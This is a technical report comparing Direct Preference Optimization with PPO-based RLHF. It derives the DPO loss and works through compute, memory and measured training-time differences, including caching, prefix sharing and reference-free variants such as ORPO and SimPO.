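# Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization compared with PPO-based RLHF: computational cost, verbosity and overfitting

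## How PPO-based RLHF and DPO train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that its responses come closer to what people want. People compare responses, and developers train a second model to score responses by predicting these preferences. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without the scoring model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a simpler way to reach the same goal with less computation.

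DPO became widely used. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a close variant. DPO has also drawn complaints that it needs a lot of compute, makes models long-winded, and overfits its training data. Whether each complaint is fair depends a good deal on what DPO is compared with.

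### The starting model and the preference pairs

Both methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model to imitate example responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which followed what became the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts with human-written demonstrations for SFT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers then continue training one copy of the SFT model, called the policy (π), and freeze another as the reference model ($\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$).

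Training also requires a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Researchers ask for comparisons because labelers struggle to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Comparisons are noisy too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a typical dataset contains many pairs that another competent person would have ranked the other way.

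To learn from such labels, a method needs some assumption about how they arise. PPO-based RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

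Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. No finite difference gives exactly 100%, which matters for overfitting. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

Real preferences do not always fit this assumption. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that different annotators want different things. But both methods rely on this assumption, so its flaws do not by themselves favour either.

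### The objective that both methods share

Given a reward, what should the policy do with it? Simply maximizing it turns out badly, for reasons given below, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

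The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a lower β allows the policy to move further from its starting point to increase the reward.

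*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for using the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, which would otherwise tend to collapse onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps that output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In the paper's experiments, human raters at first liked the summaries better as the penalty was weakened, then liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

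### The PPO pipeline

The objective depends on whole responses sampled one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and we can't differentiate through that sampling in the ordinary way. The classic solution is to learn the reward explicitly, then use reinforcement learning to optimize the objective.

Developers build the reward model by taking the SFT model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it on the preference pairs by minimizing

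$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which is just the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed label turned into a loss. This stage has overfitting problems of its own. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step solved this.

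With the reward model frozen, the PPO loop begins.

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, one token at a time. These responses are called rollouts.
2. The reward model gives every finished rollout one score. The reference model supplies the probability that it would have given each token, and the KL penalty comes out of the comparison with the policy's own probabilities.
3. A further model, the critic, predicts at every token how much reward to expect from that point on.
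4. The policy update raises the probability of tokens after which things went better than the critic predicted, and lowers the probability of tokens after which they went worse.
5. The critic update moves its predictions towards the rewards that actually arrived. Then the loop starts again with fresh rollouts.

PPO uses a critic because the reward model gives a single score to a response of several hundred words, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) writes the token-level signal, the advantage, as $A_t = G_t - V_t$, where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from token $t$ to the end and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction. The critic has to keep training throughout because it predicts how well the *current* policy will do, and the policy keeps changing (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language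 Models*, 2026).

What distinguishes PPO from older policy-gradient methods is a limit on how far one update can go. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

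If ε is 0.2, for example, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns no further credit. This clipping differs from the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the frozen starting model. Clipping only limits each step relative to the previous policy, so many small steps can still add up to a large change.

So PPO involves four models, of which DPO keeps two.

| Model | What it does | In PPO's loop | In DPO |
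|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses; the model that developers want at the end | Trained | Trained |
| Reference model | Supplies the starting point's probabilities | Frozen | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Frozen | Absent |
| Critic | Predicts the reward to come from a partial response | Trained | Absent |

The four models do not have to be the same size. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used the same size for the policy, reward model and critic, but the InstructGPT team used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

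### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the observation that the shared objective has an exact solution, which one can write down without any reinforcement learning. The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues takes a few lines. Write out the KL term, divide by −β, and maximizing the objective becomes minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

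Now define a candidate policy that takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

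The formula also shows how strongly β affects the optimal policy. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy with β at 0.5 produces the higher-reward response about seven times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

Unfortunately $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the solution useless as a direct recipe. The way round this is to run the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

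$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is now a log-ratio of two probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters, so when this expression goes in for $r(x,y_c)$ and $r(x,y_r)$, the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains contains nothing that a computer cannot evaluate. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and abbreviate the log-ratio that is left for each response as $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Then ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

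$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, except that $\hat r_\theta$, which is computed from the policy and the reference model, replaces the reward model's output. This is the implicit reward, and it is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Lambert thinks people often miss that DPO does learn a reward, which is encoded in the policy. In principle, the substitution loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent in this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

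A DPO training step takes a batch of pairs, runs both responses in each pair through the policy and the reference model, sums the token log-probabilities of each response, and computes the loss from the totals. The reference model should resemble whatever produced the responses. When no such SFT model was available, as with Anthropic's public set of 170,000 dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model.

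The derivation of DPO shows that it and PPO-based RLHF would reach the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model were true, data were unlimited and optimization were perfect. It does not show how either method behaves before reaching that optimum. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem links a given fall in the DPO loss to a given rise in expected reward. Raheja and Pochhi add that PPO applies its KL penalty throughout training, whereas in DPO the constraint holds only at the optimal solution.

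### What a DPO update does

The gradient of the loss makes that last difference easier to see:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket on the right pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. The weight scales the size of this push and is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. At the start, the policy and reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 1 gets a weight of 0.73, and a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin gets 0.27. At a correct margin of 5,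 the weight is below 0.01.

The method fails without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that consisted largely of the word "when".

The reference model appears in this gradient only inside the weight. PPO directly reduces the reward when the policy moves away from the reference model, whereas DPO only reduces the weight on a pair as its margin grows. That weight never reaches exactly zero, which leads to overfitting when the labels never contradict one another, as discussed later. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further.

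### No separate reward model, and no fresh responses

DPO has no separate reward model, and in its usual form it learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO learns from responses that the policy has just generated. These two differences explain most of the contrasts discussed later in this report.

In PPO-based RLHF, a separate reward model can score text that no human has labelled. InstructGPT's PPO stage, for example, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. If the policy produces a new kind of answer, the reward model scores it, and training uses that score whether or not it is accurate. DPO has no separate model to score responses outside its dataset. According to Besta and colleagues, it cannot directly explore beyond what the preference data covers.

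*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition of "offline" and "online" training. Some researchers class PPO as offline when its reward model stays fixed. For comparing PPO with DPO, it is useful to define the terms by where the responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses sampled from the policy as it changes. *BPO* (2024) reserves the narrower term "on-policy" for training that consistently uses samples from the current policy.

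PPO is online in this sense, but its reward model may still rest on old labels. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies whose reward model saw only labels on the original model's output with policies whose reward model received fresh labels during training. People preferred the fresh-label version 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but there was no real difference for continuing a text in a given style. At least on some tasks, then, online responses help less when the reward model is out of date.

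Training offline is also more a convention among DPO's users than a property of the loss, which works on any pair of responses, whoever wrote them. Lambert describes versions that sample new responses from the current model and label them during training. At the other extreme, he describes how the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 trained at this stage entirely on other models' responses, with the chosen ones from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. A result about "DPO" may concern any of these arrangements.

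### Three complaints, and what to compare DPO with

Comparing DPO with the SFT model it started from shows whether DPO made responses longer, but only a comparison with a PPO model trained on the same preferences shows whether the cause is DPO or preference training in general. PPO-trained summarizers were already writing longer summaries in 2020. The PPO comparison is also needed for overfitting, because PPO's reward model can overfit the same labels and its policy can then exploit the reward model's errors. Overfitting should also be checked in the responses themselves, because held-out loss can disagree with human ratings. InstructGPT's SFT model overfitted on held-out loss after one pass, but further passes improved its human ratings. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in DPO's dialogue results late in training and left open whether this was over-optimization. DPO's compute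 can sensibly be compared with that of PPO, plain SFT, and preference methods that don't use a reference model, such as ORPO and SimPO.

Whether DPO is computationally expensive depends on the alternative, so any criticism of DPO on these grounds should name the alternative. The 2023 paper promoted DPO as "computationally lightweight" compared with PPO, which uses more models and constantly generates new text during training. DPO still needs more compute than SFT, because it adds a second response to every example and runs a second model. Besta and colleagues describe it as "SFT-like, but not free". They also note that many recent systems for training reasoning use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method with no critic, so full four-model PPO is no longer the only reinforcement learning alternative to DPO.

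## Computation and memory per training step

A DPO update on one preference pair takes six model passes. Each of the two responses goes forward through the policy and the reference model, then backward through only the policy to compute the gradient. SFT takes one forward and one backward pass per example.

Besta and colleagues describe each method by its work (the total number of operations), its depth (the longest chain of operations that must run one after another) and its memory. The table below restates their results in words and adds SFT. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) replaces the critic by comparing each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

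| | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work: generation | None | None | Several responses per prompt | One or more responses per prompt |
| Work: forward passes only | None | Reference | Reference, reward model | Reference, reward model, critic |
| Work: forward and backward passes | Policy | Policy, on two responses | Policy | Policy and critic |
| Depth | One forward and one backward pass | The same | One forward pass per generated token, then scoring and training | The same as GRPO |
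| Models in memory | Policy | Policy, reference | Policy, reference, reward model | Policy, reference, reward model, critic |

Besta and colleagues' formulas show how computation and memory grow with model size and response length, but they leave out constant factors, including the factor of two for the two responses in a pair. That factor accounts for much of the difference between DPO and SFT.

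### Operations in a worked example

Suppose that every model has 8 billion parameters and every sequence, including the prompt, is 500 tokens long. A forward pass uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, or 8×10¹² for the whole sequence. A backward pass needs about twice as many because it computes gradients for the model's intermediate results as well as for its weights.

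| Unit of training | Passes (in 10¹³ operations) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one response | Policy forward 0.8, backward 1.6 | 2.4×10¹³ |
| DPO, one pair | Policy forward 1.6, backward 3.2; reference 1.6 | 6.4×10¹³ |
| GRPO, one rollout | Generation 0.8; reference 0.8; reward model 0.8; policy update 2.4 | 4.8×10¹³ |
| PPO, one rollout | As GRPO, plus critic scoring 0.8 and critic update 2.4 | 8.0×10¹³ |

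Training on a DPO pair takes 2.7 times as many operations as training on an SFT example. Of the extra 4.0×10¹³ operations, 2.4×10¹³ come from training on a second response and 1.6×10¹³ from running the reference model. Per response, DPO takes a third more operations than SFT.

These figures exclude the part of attention whose compute grows with the square of the sequence length. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, that part adds about 2% for 500 tokens and a third for 8,192 tokens, according to the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds one forward pass for each sequence a model trains on, raising SFT to 3.2×10¹³, DPO to 8.0×10¹³ and PPO to 9.6×10¹³.

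### Why PPO usually costs much more than this

By this count, one PPO rollout takes only 25% more operations than one DPO pair. PPO's greater resource use comes mostly from factors that a per-rollout operation count leaves out.

DPO trains on responses that already exist, so a GPU can process all their tokens at once. PPO generates responses during training, and the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. A 400-token response to a 100-token prompt takes one pass over the prompt and then 399 more passes, each of which loads the model's weights from memory to do very little arithmetic on a single new token. Wang and Hegde (2024) note in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* that memory speed often limits generation, while arithmetic speed mostly limits training in large enough batches.

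Generation can take a much larger share of training time than of operations. In *ReDiPPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using a rule-based answer checker and no KL penalty. With DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO, generation took 1,032 of 1,451 seconds (71%) for the first model and 75% of the time for the second, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per response. By operation count, generation would be only about a fifth of the work, although DAPO also discards some rollouts before the update, which raises generation's share. Switching to PPO added a critic, which by the same count should raise the work by 80%. It raised the time by only 27% and 21% for the two models, because a critic can process a finished response all at once.

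Besta and colleagues describe systems that hide some of the delay by scoring finished responses while longer ones are still being generated, so generation need not dominate the total time. But each response must still be generated one token at a time.

PPO also often uses several rollouts per prompt. Zhang and colleagues used eight, which in the 8-billion-parameter example would take 6.4×10¹⁴ operations per prompt, ten times as many as a DPO pair. GRPO with eight rollouts would take six times as many as a DPO pair. GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt because it compares responses within a group, but PPO can work with one.

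PPO can update the policy and critic several times on the same rollouts. Each further update adds 4.8×10¹³ operations per rollout, so eight rollouts with four updates take about 1.8×10¹⁵ operations, as many as one DPO pass over 28 pairs. DPO can also make several passes over its data, each taking 6.4×10¹³ operations per pair. A fair comparison therefore needs to include the number of passes for both methods.

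### Memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than storing it. The usual figure of 16 bytes comes from *ZeRO* (2019) and assumes the Adam optimizer with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down into 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter needs only the 2-byte working copy. For models with 8 billion parameters, this gives:

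| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 128 GB | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | 128 GB | 16 GB | 144 GB |
| GRPO | 128 GB | 32 GB | 160 GB |
| PPO | 256 GB | 32 GB | 288 GB |

DPO's reference model adds only an eighth to the memory needed for SFT. PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and nearly all of the difference comes from the critic, which has its own gradients and optimizer state.

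The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a model keeps for the backward pass. These grow with the number of tokens in a batch, so a batch of DPO pairs needs about twice as much activation memory as a batch with the same number of SFT examples. PPO also stores data about earlier tokens during generation, in the KV cache. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096 needs about 0.26 GB of KV cache at 16-bit precision for a 500-token rollout, and about 17 GB for a 32,768-token rollout. Many current models need several times less because their attention heads share some of this data.

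A careless DPO implementation can waste more memory than the reference model uses. In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) profiled DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their baseline calculated a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position, including prompt and padding positions that the loss ignores. Restricting this calculation to response tokens cut peak memory per device from 23.6 to 14.7 GB and made the step slightly faster, without changing the implicit rewards. The saving of 8.9 GB is more than the roughly 8 GB that a full 16-bit copy of the model would take.

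### Assumptions that change the figures

The 16-byte figure is a convention, and some optimizers need less. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam that stores everything in 16 bits and needs 8 bytes per parameter, including the gradient. That would reduce memory to 64 GB for SFT, 80 GB for DPO and 160 GB for PPO. The reference model would then add a quarter to the memory SFT needs, instead of an eighth, because a frozen model takes up the same memory whichever optimizer is used.

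Adapters make a bigger difference. With LoRA, the most common type, developers freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. If the adapter has 1% as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model, training needs about 17 GB before activations, or around 5 GB if the frozen weights are stored in 4 bits. Developers who start DPO with a new adapter don't need a separate reference model, because switching the adapter off restores the starting model. Apart from activations, SFT and DPO then need almost the same memory, but DPO still needs more computation. Adapter training skips most of the weight gradients, which roughly halves the computation in the backward pass, but the reference passes take as much computation as before. SFT falls to about 1.6×10¹³ operations and DPO to 4.8×10¹³, so the ratio of DPO's computation to SFT's rises from 2.7 to 3.

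Sharding splits the memory across GPUs without reducing the total. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes three stages. The first splits the optimizer state, the second also splits the gradients, and the third also splits the parameters. According to the formulas in *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023), a trained parameter takes 2 + 14/G bytes per GPU at the second stage and 16/G at the third, where G is the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs at the third stage, the example needs 16 GB per GPU for SFT, 18 GB for DPO and 36 GB for PPO. The DPO and PPO figures hold only if developers shard the reference model too. If every GPU keeps a complete copy, DPO needs 32 GB per GPU, twice as much as SFT.

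The PPO figures depend heavily on all four models being the same size. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, likewise used a 350-million-parameter reward model to train policies of up to 1.3 billion parameters with PPO. If the reward model and critic in the example each had 1 billion parameters, PPO would need 162 GB, not 288 GB. One rollout would take 4.5×10¹³ operations, fewer than a DPO pair, though PPO would still have to generate its responses. The claim that PPO needs twice the memory of DPO therefore assumes a critic as large as the policy.

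### Caching the reference probabilities

In offline DPO, the frozen reference model gives the same output for each response every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore suggests running it once over the whole dataset, saving the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and removing the model from GPU memory before training starts. TRL, a widely used training library, offers this as a setting.

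For a 70-billion-parameter model, the guide gives a saving of about 140 GB across the cluster, which matches 2 bytes per parameter. Its claim that available memory doubles is too strong for full training, where the reference model accounts for only 2 of every 18 bytes. The claim is more accurate for adapter training with a separate copy of the reference model.

Caching saves less computation than memory. If training lasts one epoch, caching only moves the reference passes earlier, and the total stays at 6.4×10¹³ operations per pair. Over three epochs, it reduces the total by 17%, from 19.2×10¹³ to 16.0×10¹³. Developers who try several learning rates or values of β on the same data can reuse the cache for every run.

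Caching the reference model's log-probabilities works at scale. *Tulu 3* (2024) used it for DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, and also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the policy separately to lower peak memory. In a test on Llama 3.1, training losses with both changes were nearly identical to those of the standard method. Caching also makes some variants practical that would otherwise need too much compute. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) compared the policy with several reference models at once, and stayed within its compute budget only by scoring the data in advance.

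Caching makes training less flexible because it ties the run to one reference model and one set of responses. Iterative DPO needs a new cache for every round of responses, and caching saves nothing if the policy produces new responses at every step.

### Sharing the prompt and skipping a backward pass

Standard DPO code joins the prompt to each response and processes the two sequences separately, so it processes the prompt twice. Wang and Hegde put the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence instead. They block attention between the two responses, so each gets the same probabilities as before. With a prompt of $p$ tokens and responses of $c$ tokens each, the largest possible speedup, if time is proportional to the number of tokens, is

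$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}.$$

This is 1.11 for a 100-token prompt with 400-token responses, and 1.67 for a 400-token prompt with 100-token responses, so the method suits summarization and long conversations better than short questions with long answers.

Wang and Hegde measured speedups of 1.07 to 1.47 on six preference datasets. Their method had to use a slower attention program, because the fastest one available to them could not handle its unusual pattern of blocked attention. Short sequences also gained less than the formula predicts. On a set of Reddit summaries, where prompts were typically 11 times as long as responses, the formula predicts a speedup of about 1.85, but the measured speedup was 1.12. Packing several examples into each sequence raised it to 1.35. On UltraFeedback, a common dataset with short prompts, the speedup was only 1.17 even with packing.

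Wu and colleagues went further and skipped some of the training computation itself. For each pair, they ran both responses forward but only one, chosen at random, backward, and doubled its gradient to compensate. On average this gives the same gradient as ordinary DPO, with more noise. In three comparisons, two on Qwen3-4B and one on Mistral-7B, training took 30–33% less time. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was slightly lower in all three, by 0.25–0.45 percentage points.

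The same experiments show that reducing the number of operations may save little time. When Wu and colleagues cut off the ends of responses at random, the models processed about 11% fewer tokens, but each step was only 2% faster.

### Dropping the reference model

Some methods remove the reference model altogether. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r\mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x) = \frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

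Here $P$ is the policy's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and λ sets the strength of the preference term. SimPO keeps the form of the DPO loss, but replaces the implicit reward with the policy's own log-probability, divided by the response's length, and requires the chosen response to win by a margin γ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the reward as

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

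Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, whereas DPO needs four. Both methods also need the same two backward passes, which take more computation than the forward passes, so ORPO saves less than half of the total. In the example, dropping the reference model reduces the total from 6.4×10¹³ to 4.8×10¹³ operations, or by 25%, and memory from 144 to 128 GB, or by 11%. *SimPO* (2024) reports similar savings on eight H100 GPUs, where SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation.

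ORPO can save more computation by also replacing the separate SFT stage. One pass of SFT on the chosen responses followed by one pass of DPO takes 8.8×10¹³ operations per pair, compared with 4.8×10¹³ for ORPO. Developers who start from an existing SFT model don't get this additional saving.

These methods have only a weak computational advantage over cached DPO. According to a footnote in *SimPO*, DPO could be just as memory-efficient if its implementation separated the reference passes from training, which was not standard practice in 2024. Caching separates them. The remaining saving is one scoring pass over the data, which takes 1.6×10¹³ operations per pair. One extra training run to tune SimPO's margin, γ, takes three times as many operations, and the margin needs tuning because raising it first improved and then worsened the win rate in the paper's experiments.

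Dropping the reference model also removes the term that ties the policy to its starting point. The SimPO paper warns that without this term, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its responses degenerate. In its experiments, properly tuned models did not collapse and stayed reasonably close to the starting model. ORPO's SFT term offers some protection because it keeps training the model on the chosen responses. Better model quality would be a stronger reason to choose either method than savings in compute and memory.

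### Mixture-of-experts models

The figures so far assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Computation depends on the number of active parameters, while memory depends on the total. For a model with 80 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token, a DPO pair still takes about 6.4×10¹³ operations, but SFT needs 1,280 GB of memory, DPO 1,440 GB, and PPO with four such models 2,880 GB. Although running the reference model takes no more computation than before, it now takes up 160 GB, so caching its output becomes much more worthwhile.

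Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe what DPO would require in such a system. They identify where the costs arise but did not run or time any post-training. Keeping the reference model in memory adds parameters and forward activations but no gradients or optimizer state, and caching its outputs avoids the second copy. A PPO critic built like the policy would be a second full model to train.

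Tao and colleagues also distinguish the tokens a model processes from those it learns from. Every prompt and padding token passes through the router and experts, and often travels between GPUs to reach them, even though the loss ignores it. DPO processes the prompt twice, once with each response. With a 400-token prompt and two 100-token responses, the model routes 1,000 tokens to learn from 200. SFT on one of those responses routes 500 to learn from 100, which is the same proportion but half as many tokens. Tao and colleagues warn that developers can't simply reuse a batch size that fitted in memory during pretraining. They recommend reporting both token counts, because a speed in tokens per second could otherwise refer to either.

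## Measured training costs and the cost of obtaining the data

Published measurements of PPO's computing time range from about the same as DPO's to around 18 times as much. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 dialogue comparisons, and ran every method on the same four H100 GPUs. DPO took 18.70 GPU-hours, GRPO 30.60 and PPO 58.11. The GRPO and PPO totals each include 12.54 GPU-hours for training the reward model. All three totals exclude SFT, which the methods shared.

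Excluding reward model training, GRPO took 18.06 GPU-hours, slightly less than DPO. A team that already had a suitable reward model would therefore have needed about the same GPU time for GRPO as for DPO. PPO would still have taken 2.4 times as long as DPO.

Older measurements vary more. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained 13-billion-parameter models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. DPO on about 60,000 pairs took 9 hours. PPO took 3 days on a 256-size pod (a cluster of TPUs), plus about 10 hours for the reward model. The experiments used pods of two sizes, 128 and 256, and the paper does not state which one the DPO run used. PPO therefore took about 9 times as much TPU time if DPO ran on the larger pod, and up to 18 times if it ran on the smaller one. In *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (multi-GPU servers) and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much node time.

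*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported the most similar training costs for PPO and DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, PPO took less than 2 hours on eight A100s and DPO took less than 3 hours on four.

| | Policy and hardware | DPO | PPO | PPO relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 7B, four H100s | 18.7 GPU-hours | 58.1 GPU-hours with reward model | 3.1 |
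| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 13B, TPUv3 pods | 9 hours, pod size not stated | 72 hours, plus about 10 for reward model | 9 to 18 |
| *Tulu 3* | One node for DPO, two for PPO | 4 node-hours | 56 node-hours | 14 |
| Dubois and colleagues | 7B, A100s | Under 12 GPU-hours | Under 16 GPU-hours without reward model | About 1.3 if both were near the limit |

### Why the ratio varies so much

AlpacaFarm's 2-hour figure for PPO covers only the 40 to 80 steps it took for performance to peak. The full schedule had 390 steps, each with 512 rollouts, and could have taken nearly 80 GPU-hours at the same speed. Developers can find the peak only by training past it and testing the checkpoints, so a first run would take longer than 2 hours.

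The DPO run in AlpacaFarm also seems to have been slow. It may have needed close to 12 GPU-hours for 10,000 pairs, while He and colleagues trained on about 17 times as many pairs in 18.7 GPU-hours. H100s are faster than A100s, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference in GPU-hours per pair. The near parity is probably partly due to an inefficient DPO implementation.

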